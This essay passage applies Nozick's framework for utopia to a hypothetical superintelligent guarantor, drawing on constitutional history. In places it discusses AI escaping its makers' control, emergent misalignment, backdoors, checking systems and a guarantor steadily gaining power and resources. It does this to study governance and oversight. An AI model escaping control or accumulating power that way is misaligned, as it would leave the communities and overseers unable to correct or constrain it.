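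But a community can talk to its members far more often than researchers can. Suppose one chat a month adds 13 points, and 40 percent of the total survives until the next chat. The total would level off at about 22 points. With a chat every day and the same rate of forgetting, it would exceed 100 points, which is impossible on this scale. The effects must therefore stop accumulating at some point, but these experiments don't show where.

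A ban on all persuasion by AI would be too broad, because it would silence Nozick's missionaries and prevent a lot of honest advice. But forbidding people only from telling an AI to persuade would not prevent all of the influence. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), voice conversations with an AI shifted people's opinions even when it had no instructions to persuade them.

Limiting AI systems to human speed is more promising, because the guarantor could count words and seconds without judging anyone's arguments. Members could waive the limit for a tutor or a doctor. But Hackenburg and colleagues tested only how such a limit affects opinions. It might not reduce AI systems' effect on signatures, since presenting many facts, which changes people's opinions, was the least effective way of getting them to sign.

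The guarantor should also forbid communities from cutting off an adult who asks to hear the other side. This rule is compatible with Nozick's objection to compulsory information, because nobody would have to listen. It won't help someone who has lost the wish to ask, so the guarantor must also ban directly altering people's minds without their consent.

Some people might consent to being manipulated. A convert troubled by doubts could ask the elders to remove them with a drug. Nozick, who would let people sell themselves into slavery, would probably allow this. The guarantor should probably require at least a waiting period. Nozick rejected waiting periods for people who join a new community, but they can leave if they have made a mistake, whereas the convert will never want to leave after taking the drug.

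The guarantor's own influence is also a danger. If a highly persuasive AI taught the children's class, it could empty the town in a generation by persuading the children to leave, without saying anything false. A human teacher or an AI limited to human speed would be safer. The elders should be able to see the lessons, but not a child's request to leave.

### Minds built to stay

A community could create members who already agree with it instead of persuading anyone. Ramsahoye suggests that states could eventually manufacture members whose values fit the state from the start, and would then have no need to stop them from leaving. These members might be digital people, minds that run as software and that their makers can copy like other programs. Nozick's model stipulates that no one creates such members, but in the real world somebody would have to enforce a ban.

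Suppose the commune creates a thousand digital members who love equal sharing. They know about the city and are free to move there, but none of them does. Their staying shows their designers' skill rather than the commune's merits. If they enjoy their lives, though, it is hard to say that anyone has wronged them. Nobody took away an earlier wish to leave, and the parents in the religious town also try to raise children who will want to stay.

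The guarantor could turn Nozick's stipulation into a law against giving a mind any trait that its creator knows will make it want above all to stay where it was created. That would be a reasonable rule for parents, who can't predict their children's wishes very well. But a superintelligent designer might predict nearly everything a mind will want, and the law would then forbid it from creating almost any mind that would most want to stay.

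A better rule would be narrower, forbidding anyone to create a person who would be unable to want to leave a commune even if life there became terrible. Designers could still make people who are happy in their commune, but some of those people would ask to leave if it began to mistreat them. The guarantor would have trouble checking compliance in advance, because it would need to know how a mind would react to conditions that mind had never experienced.

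### Suffering without an exit

A digital mind might desperately want to leave but be unable to. Its owner could cut its connection to everyone else, or run it for an hour and then delete it. Officers at the town gate couldn't help, and people outside might not even know it existed. In a discussion of contracts, Forethought notes that a computer devoted to producing bliss would probably look much the same from space as one running copies of a particular person. A computer full of suffering minds would presumably look similar too.

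Forethought's three-part code includes a ban on astronomical suffering, aimed at suffering many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming. Forethought justifies the ban by arguing that outsiders might be unable to help the victims. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the defenses that protect peaceful systems from conquest will also keep outsiders from rescuing victims in cruel ones.

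For Nozick's framework, it matters just as much that the victims can't leave. A bad community is supposed to lose its members, and if it holds them by force, the guarantor can free them. Neither check works for minds that their owner has sealed inside a computer in a star system that nobody can enter.

This prohibition may have to stay in force longer than Forethought's other prohibitions. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another. By then, a disaster that destroyed one galaxy could no longer spread to the rest. But Forethought acknowledges that suffering would then go unprevented.

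Some beings that can suffer may be too simple to have a view about where they live. Nozick's notes quote the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason. But in Nozick's model, only rational creatures can imagine another world and move to it. A community could therefore be stable while its animals, or simple digital minds, lived in agony.

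Limiting a rule to "astronomical" suffering leaves another gap, because a colony could torture one digital person for a century without coming close to the threshold. A rule based on exit would protect that person by forbidding anyone to keep a mind in suffering it wants to escape, but it wouldn't protect a creature that can't form such a wish. The guarantor would need both rules, and also the power to inspect computers, a power Nozick never mentioned.

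### Whether a floor takes sides

Rules like these set a minimum standard that every community has to meet. Bader's argument from common ground counts against such standards, because any restriction on communities may keep someone from the community they think best. The elders could raise this objection to the children's class, and a sect that considered pain purifying could raise it to a ban on suffering. If the guarantor may protect people from a bad upbringing, it has to decide what a bad upbringing is. Its standards might rise until only liberal communities could meet them.

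Defenders of floors can reply that floors complete the right of exit. Nozick could allow communities to be illiberal because their members were free to leave, but this justification fails for members who can't know about leaving, can't want to leave or can't do so. Ramsahoye similarly would generally leave societies alone, but only if they meet minimum liberal standards, particularly freedom to leave and enter. If a regime used the principle of non-interference to trap its members, he would allow non-violent, targeted intervention.

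Bader's own reasoning helps these defenders. He counts people's wishes about their own community but excludes an imperialist's wishes about how others must live. A father's wish that his daughter never hear of the city is partly a wish about another person's life, and so is an owner's wish to keep suffering minds. If children and created minds count as people with wishes of their own, the guarantor can overrule the father and the owner for the same reason it stops the town's militia.

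The father can answer that his community exists to raise children in the faith, so his wish concerns his own way of life. He is partly right, and this is a good reason to keep the required minimum low. It should include a short class, basic schooling and a way to ask for help, but he should not have to accept a liberal education on his daughter's behalf.

The guarantor should protect people from what others plan for them, but not from a hard life they knowingly choose. It may stop a colony from creating tormented minds, but should leave alone a colony of ascetics who fast and sleep on stone. Forethought's prohibition might apply to both colonies if there were enough ascetics. The hardest case is a mind whose maker designed it to want pain. Its wish may be as sincere as an ascetic's, but the maker planned it. To decide whether to intervene, the guarantor would have to judge whether pain is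 bad for someone who wants it, which is the kind of question Nozick wanted people to answer for themselves.

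## Outside threats and the guarantor's monopoly of force

The guarantor cannot enforce any of its rules if it is defeated. If an outside army conquered the valley, it would impose its own rules on the commune, the town and the city, and nobody could escape them by moving from one to another. The same would happen if the city secretly built a force stronger than the guarantor's. The guarantor therefore has to defend the framework against outsiders and stay stronger than anyone inside it.

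Defence against outsiders is difficult to sell to one community at a time. Suppose guarding the mountain passes costs 90 a year and is worth 50 to each of three communities. No community would pay for it alone, and each would rather let the other two pay, since soldiers in the passes protect everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Nozick's minimal state in Part I sells protection to clients and doesn't tax anyone. It adds that he could have defended a tax on his own terms. In Part I, he allows people to override some rights if they fully compensate the owner. By that reasoning, the guarantor may take 30 from each community if it gives each one protection worth 50. Nozick used the same idea to justify the guarantor's monopoly of force.

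### A monopoly nobody planned

Nozick begins Part I with people living without a state. They defend themselves and punish those who wrong them, which leads to feuds because each side thinks the other still owes it something. They form groups whose members help each other, but then everyone is always on call and one quarrelsome member can drag the rest into disputes. So some people start selling protection.

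When clients of two protective agencies quarrel, the agencies may fight. If one keeps winning, the loser's clients switch to it. If each wins near its own headquarters, they end up with separate territories. If they are evenly matched, they agree to let a third party judge their disputes. In all three cases, almost everyone in an area ends up under one system. Nozick thought this market tends towards monopoly because the value of protection depends on how strong everyone else's protectors are, so customers won't settle for a weaker agency.

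The dominant agency is not yet a state, because some people still enforce their own rights. The commune and the city might hire the agency while the religious town does not. Suspected thieves in the town are tried by being made to hold a hot iron, and the town might want to try a man from the commune this way. Nozick held that anyone may resist an unreliable or unfair trial, and that an agency may do this for its clients. The agency therefore publishes a list of the methods it accepts and punishes anyone who tries its clients by a method it considers unreliable.

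The town can complain that its trials might never have harmed an innocent person, and that without them it can't deter thieves from the commune. Nozick answered that the agency owes the town compensation for the ban, just as people who forbid someone with epilepsy to drive owe him help with taxi fares. Under this principle of compensation, they owe him only his net loss from the ban. If he needs 5,000 a year for taxis but saves 3,000 by not running a car, they owe him 2,000.

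The cheapest way to compensate the town is to protect it. If the agency's simplest policy costs 80 a year and the town used to spend 50 a year on its own police, the agency may charge the town 50, and its paying clients cover the other 30. The clients owe less if the town can easily afford more than 50. This policy protects the town only against the agency's own clients, so the town still has a reason to buy full protection. Once the agency protects the people it has disarmed, Nozick considers it a minimal state.

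Nozick held that the agency may have a right to ban the town's trials only on condition that it pays. This was his reply to the objection that the agency either has a right to ban them, and owes nothing, or has no such right and should stop. The philosopher Helga Varden explains that this step matters because it lets the state override independent enforcers' right to enforce justice, even without their actual consent, given the risk they pose. But the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that elsewhere in the book, Nozick requires a person's agreement before anyone takes what belongs to them, and does not accept payment as a substitute.

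### An agency that judges itself

The agency also decides for itself whose methods are unreliable. The town may sincerely believe that God guides the iron and that the agency's juries are little better than a lottery. Nozick admitted that although everyone has the same right to stop unfair trials, only the strongest agency can use it against everybody else and act purely "by its own lights".

In *Justice Entrepreneurship In a Free Market*, George H. Smith objects that an agency's confidence in its own methods gives it no authority over others. If its methods are reliable, any other agency may use equally reliable ones, and if they aren't, imposing them is unjust. Smith also asks who would oversee such a "super-agency".

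Smith is right that an agency's size doesn't make its trials fair. But two confident agencies will sometimes disagree, and then somebody's decision has to be final. The anarchist economist Murray Rothbard, in an essay on the Mises Institute's website, thought it absurd to think that agencies wouldn't agree in advance on courts of appeal. Nozick had allowed for this and treated agencies that share a court as parts of one system. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that agencies in such a network might still compete too much to count as a state. This hardly matters for the framework, because several agencies under one court can provide the final decisions the valley needs. A single agency that answers to no court is more dangerous, because nobody else can correct its mistakes.

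A superintelligence might judge the safety of other AI systems better than any human could, but it would be judging systems that could replace it. If it rejected every rival design, people would need an independent way to tell whether those designs were dangerous. Nozick similarly argued that people facing trial have a right to information showing that the procedure is reliable and fair, and that they may resist the procedure until they get it. A guarantor that applied this rule to other systems but not to itself could justify its position only by its strength.

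In *Free societies in space*, Sandberg (2014) compares Nozick to a physicist who shows on a blackboard that a solution exists, and people who build real governments to engineers. Even if Nozick's argument succeeds, it shows only that a monopoly of force could arise without violating anyone's rights, not that a particular guarantor will behave well once it has one.

### From keeping the peace to inspecting computers

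The ban on rival superintelligences in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* follows from the duty to keep the peace, because the night watchman can't stop an invader who has a stronger system. Enforcing the ban may require extensive oversight of training, in which developers use huge numbers of computer chips to build an AI system's abilities, so the night watchman needs access to data centres. Forethought's nightwatchmen might also have to monitor every large industrial site in a star system, since a colony could use its factories to build weapons or probes.

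The night watchman also needs resources to keep improving itself, so that the limit on other systems can rise. The essay suggests letting it earn them in the world economy. Each step makes sense given the one before, but a guarantor whose only task was to keep the peace now supervises an industry, earns an income and has an ongoing reason to become more powerful.

The limit on other systems also depends on how many of them could combine. Suppose the guarantor has a strength of 100 and its opponents' strengths add up. Ten communities with systems of strength 9 can't defeat it together, but ten with systems of strength 11 can. If the guarantor doubles its strength, it can double each community's limit, though its lead over each community doubles too.

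Nozick thought that if an agency turned to robbery, the others might unite in such a coalition to stop it. A guarantor that no coalition can defeat is safe from imperialists, but nobody could stop it if it turned to robbery itself.

Nozick's own principles support only part of a ban on rival superintelligences. He held that a country may not attack a neighbour merely because the neighbour is growing stronger and might attack one day. Similarly, an agency may not forbid people to join its competitors. But if the neighbour has begun the countdown to using a new weapon, the country may strike first, even if the weapon probably won't work. Nozick thought the difference was whether somebody still has to make another wrong decision before the harm can happen, rather than how likely the harm is.

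If the commune builds a superintelligence that reliably obeys it, this is like the neighbour growing stronger, because the system won't attack anyone unless the commune orders it to. Switching on a system that may escape the commune's control is more like starting the countdown, because the system could then attack without any further decision by the commune. Under Nozick's principle, the guarantor may forbid the one that may escape but has to tolerate the obedient one.

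Nozick knew that waiting could leave the defenders too weak to resist later, but thought it "not absurd" to require them to wait. This may be acceptable when a country would lose some of its advantage by waiting, but it is much harder to accept if a single order to an obedient superintelligence could permanently end the framework. The guarantor should be able to insist on safeguards before anyone has such a system, although Nozick's theory does not allow this.

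### What the guarantor owes for a ban

Suppose the commune wanted its superintelligence for medical research. Under Nozick's principle, the commune may be owed no compensation for the ban, because he compares people's situation with the normal one, not with what they would otherwise have had. If no community has a superintelligence, a commune without one is in the normal situation.

This result seems wrong when the guarantor has the forbidden technology itself. Suppose a disease kills 20 of the commune's members a year, and the commune could have found a cure with the AI system it may not build. If the guarantor can find the cure cheaply, it should provide it. Cash would be a poor substitute if nobody else could sell the commune a cure, and the commune can benefit from a drug without having a dangerous AI system. The guarantor could also compensate the commune by letting it use a weaker system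 that the guarantor has inspected.

Nozick's principle is clearer about defence. A community that has to give up the best available means of defending itself is like the town that had to give up its trials, so the guarantor owes it protection even if it can't pay. Promising this protection may also make people more willing to accept the ban. *How to make the future better* recommends protecting national sovereignty after AGI (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) arrives, so that other countries feel less need to race to build it. It also warns against letting one country dominate, because even a democracy could become autocratic once it no longer needs people as workers or soldiers. A promise of protection is therefore worth much less if one great power controls the guarantor.

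The duty to compensate would also discourage unnecessary bans. Nozick applied it strictly to locking people up because they might commit crimes. He thought the public might have to house them in a guarded resort so pleasant that other people would try to get sent there. He used the example to show how much preventive detention should cost those who demand it, not to recommend such resorts. If the communities that feel safer because of a ban on superintelligence had to share its costs, they would have a reason to keep the ban narrow.

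### Acting before the crime

On Earth, a guarantor can sometimes wait for a crime and punish it afterwards. But ships sent from Earth to punish an attack only a hundred light-years away would arrive at least two hundred years after it. Forethought adds that it isn't clear who would punish the attackers. Doing so might be difficult and take a lot of resources, so nearby colonies would rather strengthen their own defences and leave the job to someone else.

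Punishment is useless against vacuum decay, however far away it starts, because no warning could outrun the bubble and nobody inside it would survive to punish those responsible.

The more star systems there are, the more reliable the nightwatchmen also have to be. A billion galaxies with a million inhabited systems each would contain a quadrillion systems. If each system had a one in a trillion chance of destroying everything, independently of the others, disaster would be practically certain. To keep the total risk at 1 percent, each system's chance would have to be about one in a hundred quadrillion. Forethought therefore wants completely reliable nightwatchmen. It concedes that nobody can build them today, but thinks that backups, error correction and software mathematically proved correct may make them possible.

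The argument relies on unsettled physics. Forethought calls the possible ways of destroying the universe scientifically uncertain and hopes that triggering vacuum decay is physically impossible. If it is, and nothing else could destroy the universe, a failed nightwatchman might ruin one star system without endangering the rest. Perfect reliability would then matter much less, although a nightwatchman could still help prevent conquest and extreme suffering.

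Forethought's argument also assumes that star systems are easier to defend than to attack. If they aren't, colonies have more to fear from their neighbours, which strengthens the case for nightwatchmen. How much a nightwatchman has to watch depends on what it takes to launch a probe at nearly the speed of light. If only an enormous factory can do it, the nightwatchman can concentrate on a few sites, but if a small workshop is enough, the nightwatchman has to look almost everywhere.

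Forethought suggests waiting to settle space until technology is close to its limits, because people will then know which dangers the nightwatchmen must prevent. This is good advice, but waiting helps only if everyone does it. Somebody would have to stop early launches from the solar system, so the framework would need a strong guarantor on Earth before the first nightwatchman left.

### Surveillance and shared flaws

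A guarantor that has to act before a crime needs to know what people are planning or building. One commenter on the night-watchman essay argued that police need a specific reason to search a house because they enforce many laws and can't forget what they have seen. An AI inspector could enforce only a ban on self-replicating weapons, such as engineered viruses, and its operators could then erase its memory of everything except its report. The commenter thought broader searches could be justified with such an inspector.

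Another commenter replied that nobody should believe a government that promises to search only for bioweapons. Even if the promise is true at first, the power to search will tempt officials to use it for other purposes. Forethought agrees that no present government should have this power, since governments can also use tools for finding terrorists to find dissidents. It expects people will eventually be able to build secure AI systems that provably can't go beyond a precisely defined task.

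Even an honest inspector will make mistakes. Suppose it checks a million laboratories, ten of which are making a plague. If it detects 99 percent of the guilty ones and wrongly accuses one honest laboratory in a thousand, it will accuse about 1,000 honest laboratories and ten guilty ones. The guarantor should therefore inspect an accused laboratory more closely before destroying anything.

Forethought proposes adjusting surveillance to the danger. The guarantor can tolerate some tax evasion but no attempt to trigger vacuum decay. In the valley, it would inspect the city's data centres often and a religious town without advanced technology very rarely. The town would keep most of its privacy, though its elders might still resent a guarantor that could enter whenever it chose.

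It may be impossible to keep inspections narrow if dangerous technology becomes cheap. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan warns that newly discovered techniques might greatly increase the danger of AI models that anyone can already download. Inspectors who checked only large training runs would then miss the threat. Some biologists might agree to inspect one another's laboratories, but as a commenter on the night-watchman essay noted, this hardly helps if the dangerous thing is cheap and easy to make.

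With one guarantor, a single flaw could also affect everyone. Forethought worries about a bug that all the nightwatchmen share, and suggests using several very different designs. But this makes it more likely that at least one design is flawed. If each design independently has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, using ten designs instead of one raises the chance that at least one is flawed from 1 percent to almost 10 percent.

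Whether one design or ten is safer depends on the flaw. If the flaw makes a nightwatchman oppress the people it guards, ten designs are safer, because a flaw in one would affect only about a tenth of the systems. If it lets a colony destroy the universe, ten designs are more dangerous, because one failure is enough. Each system could also carry three different designs, any of which could stop a forbidden act. If their flaws were independent, all three would be flawed only one time in a million. But any one of the three could also wrongly stop a harmless act.

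A commenter on the night-watchman essay preferred separate night watchmen for separate territories, with people free to move between them. This resembles Nozick's framework one level up, with territories in place of communities. It would protect well against oppression, but it wouldn't work against a plague or an escaped superintelligence, because the most permissive territory would endanger all the others.

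Finally, Forethought replies that most lives might be lived after the nightwatchmen had switched themselves off. That would greatly reduce the total harm from surveillance, but it wouldn't help anyone who lived before then.

### Whether to trust such a guarantor now

All these proposals need an AI system that does its job and nothing else. The night-watchman essay assumes that researchers have largely learned how to build one, but in 2026 they have not. The AI Futures Project recommends a delay, largely to give alignment research time to get ahead of AI's growing abilities. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence, but do think people can slow it down enough for the world to prepare.

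One commenter on the night-watchman essay pointed to emergent misalignment, in which training an AI system on a narrow task also changes how it behaves in unrelated situations. A system trained to keep the peace might acquire values its makers never intended, so countries couldn't rely on it to be neutral.

People also could not find out whether a superintelligent guarantor was honest just by talking to it, since people in the persuasion experiments could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false. Communities would need evidence from outside the conversation, such as tests and inspections of the system. Until they have it, they may refuse such a guarantor under the standard Nozick set for trials.

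The essay suggests a conventional treaty for a world that doesn't fully trust its AI systems. The major powers would build stronger AI gradually and let each other check how they trained it. A treaty can't stop a determined cheat as reliably as a superintelligence could, but the countries that signed it could still change it if it turned out to be a mistake.

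## Limits on the guarantor and on new rules

If people can correct a guarantor's rules, they can also add to them, and nothing in Nozick's book would keep his list of rules short. He left the question of how to control the guarantor to other writers, but one of his notes quotes a 1955 book on federalism, edited by Arthur MacMahon, that found no satisfactory solution in theory. If a federal government may use force to make its members do their duty, nothing adequately prevents it from turning the federation into a centralised state, but if it may not, strong members can go their own way. The valley's guarantor has to be able to use force, so the danger there is centralisation.

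The United States and the European Union both gave their central institutions only certain listed powers. Their histories show how such lists grow.

### A short clause that Congress rarely used

The US Constitution requires the United States to guarantee every state "a Republican Form of Government" and to protect it against invasion. This Guarantee Clause gives the national government a job like the guarantor's, since it combines defence with a minimum standard for how each member governs itself. The Constitution doesn't define "republican", so a national government that wanted to control the states could have interpreted the word broadly to justify doing so.

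A dispute in Rhode Island tested the clause. In the early 1840s, the state still used its colonial charter of 1663, and most men without land couldn't vote. Reformers led by Thomas Dorr wrote their own constitution, held elections and claimed to be the lawful government. The charter government defeated them. One of Dorr's supporters then sued a militiaman for breaking into his house, arguing that the militiaman had served an unlawful government. In *Luther v. Borden* (1849), the Supreme Court refused to choose between the two governments. Justia's *Guarantee of Republican Form of Government* explains that the Court treated such questions as political and left Congress to decide which government is established in a state and whether it is republican.

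Congress has seldom used this authority. EBSCO's *Guarantee clause and the Supreme Court* mentions that Lincoln cited the clause to justify suppressing the Southern rebellion, and that Congress relied on it for the Reconstruction laws after the Civil War. According to the National Constitution Center, the Supreme Court has more recently left open whether it might hear some claims under the clause.

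This power stayed small mostly because Congress had no wish to use it, not because precise wording or judges limited it. When Congress did want to use it, the clause was broad enough to support remaking whole state governments. Nozick's rules would have required some intervention in the South, whose states had held millions of people who were not free to leave. But a guarantor could also leave a vague minimum standard unused for a century and then apply it to communities that had never expected it.

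### Twelve acres of wheat

Federal power grew much more through another clause, which lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. In 1895, the Supreme Court read it narrowly. A group of companies controlled about 98 percent of American sugar refining, but the Court held that federal antitrust law couldn't be applied to them because refining was manufacture, not commerce. For decades, judges also distinguished between direct effects on commerce, which Congress could regulate, and indirect ones, which it couldn't. They moved away from that distinction in 1937.

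The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) took the new approach very far. Roscoe Filburn kept cows and poultry on a farm in Ohio. The government limited him to 11.1 acres of wheat to keep the price up, but he sowed 23. The extra land produced 239 bushels, and the government demanded a penalty of 49 cents on each, or $117.11. Filburn objected that the law applied even to wheat a farmer never sold, and that feeding his own animals was a local matter. The Court ruled against him, reasoning that a farmer who grows his own wheat doesn't need to buy any, and that many farmers doing the same would push down the national price, even though Filburn's own share of the market was trivial.

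One rule had created the need for another. In 1941, farmers in the government's programme received about $1.16 a bushel, while the world price was 40 cents. The higher the government pushed the price, the more a farmer saved by growing his own feed, and the more home-grown wheat undermined the programme. If the government had left the price alone, it would have had little reason to restrict the wheat Filburn grew to feed his hens.

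A vote didn't prevent this growth either. The quota would have lapsed if more than a third of the farmers voting had opposed it, but 81 percent supported it, and the quota bound the rest too.

The same reasoning would be dangerous in the valley. Suppose the guarantor may prevent anything that substantially affects other communities. A commune that grows its own food deprives the city's shops of two hundred customers, and if many communes do this, the city loses a lot of trade. The guarantor could then regulate self-sufficiency, even though it may be the main reason people joined the commune.

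### A gun in a school

The U.S. Supreme Court set the limit in *United States v. Lopez* (1995). A twelfth-grade student had carried a handgun into his school in San Antonio, which was a federal crime under a 1990 law. The government argued that guns in schools lead to violent crime, which raises insurance costs across the country and discourages travel. It also argued that guns disrupt lessons, and that badly educated children become less productive workers.

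The Court struck down the law by five votes to four. Chief Justice Rehnquist pointed out that the same argument would let Congress regulate marriage, divorce and child custody, since family life also affects how productive people are. It would even let Congress set the curriculum of every school. Carrying a gun near a school was not an economic activity, so the Court refused to add up the effects of many such cases, as it had done with wheat.

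In *A government of limited and enumerated powers*, Calabresi welcomed this revival of limited government as long overdue, complaining that the doctrine had gone more than fifty years without proper enforcement. But the revival has been modest, because limiting one power does little if the government can use another to get the same result. Congress passed the school gun law again in 1996, this time for guns that had moved in or otherwise affected interstate commerce, which covers nearly every gun. Teaching American History's *US v. Lopez* describes a similar result in 2012, when the Court held that the commerce power did not let Congress require people to buy health insurance, but upheld the requirement on other grounds.

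### How the European Union grew

Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU may act only within the powers its members have given it, and the members keep the rest. Its power to harmonise laws for the single market has worked somewhat like the American commerce power. In 1998, the EU used it to ban nearly all tobacco advertising, including on ashtrays and parasols in cafés. Germany sued, and in 2000 the European Court of Justice annulled the ban, partly because banning advertisements on ashtrays did nothing to help trade between countries. The EU passed a narrower ban in 2003, which the court later upheld.

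But the EU also gained major powers by amendment. Every member has to ratify a new treaty, so each has a veto, but the members still agreed to treaties that added environmental policy, a common currency and a common foreign policy. Some governments wanted these additions, and others got something in return, such as the British and Danish exemptions from the currency. A veto lets each member block rules it rejects, but the list of rules can still grow whenever all the members agree to add to it.

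Article 7 lets the EU suspend the voting rights of a member that seriously and persistently violates values such as democracy and the rule of law. The leaders of all the other members must first agree that it has done so. The European Commission began the procedure against Poland in 2017, and the European Parliament began it against Hungary in 2018. Each government could protect the other with its veto. The Commission ended Poland's case in 2024, after a new government had taken office, and Poland never lost its vote. By then, the EU could also withhold money from members whose violations threatened its budget.

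If the guarantor needed every other community's consent to free a woman from the religious town, it would fail as soon as a second town was also holding people. The guarantor must therefore be able to enforce the right to leave without unanimous consent.

Article 50 lets a member leave the EU without the others' permission, as Britain did in 2020. This right is a strong check on new rules. Nozick's communities have no such right against the guarantor, and they couldn't have it in full. If the religious town could leave the framework, its elders could withdraw it and then stop residents from leaving. But communities could have the right to withdraw from the guarantor's optional services, such as Forethought's public goods. Those services could then grow only as long as people found them worth paying for, while the bans on conquest and on holding people would still apply to everyone.

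### What carries over to a machine

A guarantor with a fixed remit would lack some of the motives behind this growth. Members of Congress have to win elections, and wheat farmers are among the voters they need. A night watchman that works as intended has no voters to please and does not seek a larger role.

But Congress's power also grew because the country changed. Local businesses became national, so more of what people did in one state affected people in another. A rule about effects then covered more conduct, even though nobody had changed its wording. A machine's remit could grow in the same way.

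A rule against substantial effects might expand faster under a superintelligent guarantor than under judges. In 1935, Justice Cardozo warned against a view of causation that would abolish the difference between national and local matters, since even faint motion at the edge of a society reaches "recording instruments at the center". Judges could ignore most of these faint effects because nobody could measure them. A superintelligence might be able to trace how marriages in the town change wages in the city ten years later, so the rule would reach further as the guarantor got better at finding effects.

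A remit defined by what crosses a border, such as soldiers, waste, disease or weapons, would be safer. The guarantor could then add up the waste that twelve workshops put into the river, but not the decisions of twelve households to bake their own bread. This would leave some real harms alone, as the Court did with the sugar companies, but that is a better risk to take with a guarantor that nobody can easily overrule.

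### Who reads the remit

The night-watchman essay compares the agreed text of the remit to a model spec, a document that sets out how an AI system should behave. Before the system started work, the major powers would verify that its builders had trained it on that text and had not given it a backdoor, a hidden way to control it. The author hopes for at least half the transparency this would need, so that the powers would mostly trust the process.

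Such checks could expose a secret instruction, but they couldn't settle what an agreed instruction means. The wording of the commerce clause was the same in 1895 and 1942, but the Supreme Court read it much more broadly in 1942. Rehnquist accepted that a government of limited powers will always face some uncertainty about where its powers end. Engineers might prove that a nightwatchman follows a rule to protect property, but its actions might still surprise everyone who agreed to the rule.

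The essay suggests that the ASI could resolve unclear cases by simulating a particular panel of people and doing whatever they would agree on. Nobody could bribe or threaten a simulated panel, and it could hear thousands of cases a day. But the guarantor would be running its own judges and choosing what evidence to show them. The judges might also keep reasoning as their originals did when the simulation was made, so a simulation of the 1895 Supreme Court might still protect the sugar companies.

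Real courts change as their members do. Teaching American History notes that the Lopez decision reflected appointments by Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush. New judges let the law adapt, but they also give every faction a reason to fight over appointments, and a single appointment can decide a five-to-four case.

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib discuss a related proposal to let a superintelligence do humanity's moral reflection. In the version they consider liberal, the superintelligence may publish its conclusions and argue for them publicly, but it has no special power to impose them. A simulated panel could likewise give its ruling and reasons, and a court of real people, whose members the communities could replace, would decide whether to follow the ruling.

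### Dividing the guarantor

The night-watchman essay also considers splitting the guarantor into three systems. One would decide what to do, another would check that the decision was within the guarantor's remit, and a third would carry it out. The commenter who worried about emergent misalignment thought some division like this was necessary.

This protects well against one system going wrong, but less well against gradual growth in the guarantor's remit. In Filburn's case, Congress passed the law, the Secretary of Agriculture enforced it and the Supreme Court upheld it. The three branches were separate, but they agreed that the national government should do more. Systems trained on similar material might agree even more easily, so the communities, not the guarantor, should choose who builds the system that checks the remit.

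The guarantor could also have separate systems for separate tasks, such as preventing biological attacks, stopping unsafe AI and negotiating between countries. This would better limit the growth of its power, because a system built to stop plagues would have no authority over trade. However, each system might leave a new danger for the others to handle.

If China and the United States each built a night watchman to oversee the other, each system would probably resist new rules that hurt the country that built it. But neither would have much reason to resist a rule that burdened only smaller countries, such as a ban on everyone else building advanced AI, so smaller countries would need their own vote on new rules.

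### Amendment and expiry

The night-watchman essay would require a consensus of the major powers to change the night watchman's duties or retire it. How well this works depends on how many powers have a veto. Suppose each power independently has a 90 percent chance of accepting a good amendment. Five powers would all accept it 59 percent of the time, but twenty would do so only 12 percent of the time. If each has a 20 percent chance of accepting a bad amendment, all five would accept it about once in 3,000 times. Unanimity blocks nearly every bad amendment, but it also blocks most good ones once many powers have a veto.

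Giving only a few powers a vote makes good changes easier, but a guarantor that answers to five great powers is likely to end up with rules that suit those five. Goldstein and Salib explain why with a theory of how leaders stay in office. Suppose a leader has 1,000 to spend, enough to provide clean water worth 5 to each person in the country. If he needs only ten supporters, he can give each of them 100 in cash instead. If he needs 501, the cash comes to about 2 each, so he will win more support with the water.

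One could also make rules easy to remove and hard to add. This would work for Forethought's taxes but not for the right of exit, because removing that right would let communities imprison their members. Nozick wanted the framework to stay voluntary permanently while its details remained open to change. That suggests entrenching only a few rules, such as the bans on conquest and on holding people against their will.

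Other rules could expire. Suppose the guarantor gains a new rule every two years, or fifty in a century, and each rule lapses after twenty years unless the communities renew it. If they renew half of the rules that come up, about 19 will be in force at the end of the century, compared with about 41 if they renew nine out of ten. Expiry therefore helps only if people are willing to let rules lapse. Forethought's idea of switching off the nightwatchmen once galaxies have drifted far apart would not limit their rules before then.

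### Testing the limits on a new weapon

Forethought recognises that all these choices involve a dilemma. A code that covers too much and is too hard to update may prevent moral and social progress. But if it covers too little or is too easy to update, people will find ways around it or change it for bad purposes.

The US Constitution provides an example of excessive rigidity. Until 1808, it forbade Congress to ban the import of slaves and forbade anyone to amend that clause, so one of the worst provisions in the document was among the hardest to change. The protection was temporary, though, and Congress banned the trade as soon as it could.

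Suppose a chemist in the city discovers that a cheap machine many farms use to grow yeast can also grow a fungus that would destroy every wheat crop in the valley. If the guarantor's code is a fixed list of forbidden weapons, the fungus isn't on it, and someone could release it while the communities were negotiating an amendment. A ban on anything that could cause mass harm would cover the fungus immediately, but it might also cover the yeast machines and the chemistry lessons in the city's schools. If a simple majority could add weapons to the list, it could ban the fungus the next day, but the town and the commune could use the same procedure to ban the city's films as psychological weapons.

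Forethought's provisions suggest a solution, because they require a vote to add a prohibition but not to apply an existing one to a new discovery. If someone discovers a new way to destroy the universe, the nightwatchmen only need to hear about it, since the code already forbids destroying the universe. Similarly, a rule against destroying other communities' food supply would cover the fungus as soon as the guarantor knew it existed. The guarantor could then stop a person from growing it to use as a weapon without waiting for a vote.

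The yeast machines are a harder case because the guarantor may be unable to stop the fungus without inspecting every machine, and most of them belong to people who only want to bake bread. The government came to regulate Filburn's wheat in the same way, because enforcing one rule required another that restricted ordinary farming. The guarantor should therefore need separate permission for the inspections.

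In a framework of a hundred communities, the guarantor could start with a ninety-day emergency order for inspecting only these machines. During that time, an independent panel would test whether the fungus was as dangerous as the guarantor claimed. The inspections would then end unless at least eighty communities voted to renew them. Requiring all hundred to agree would be a mistake, because a single community that profited from the machines could stop the inspections. Farms that lost income would receive compensation.

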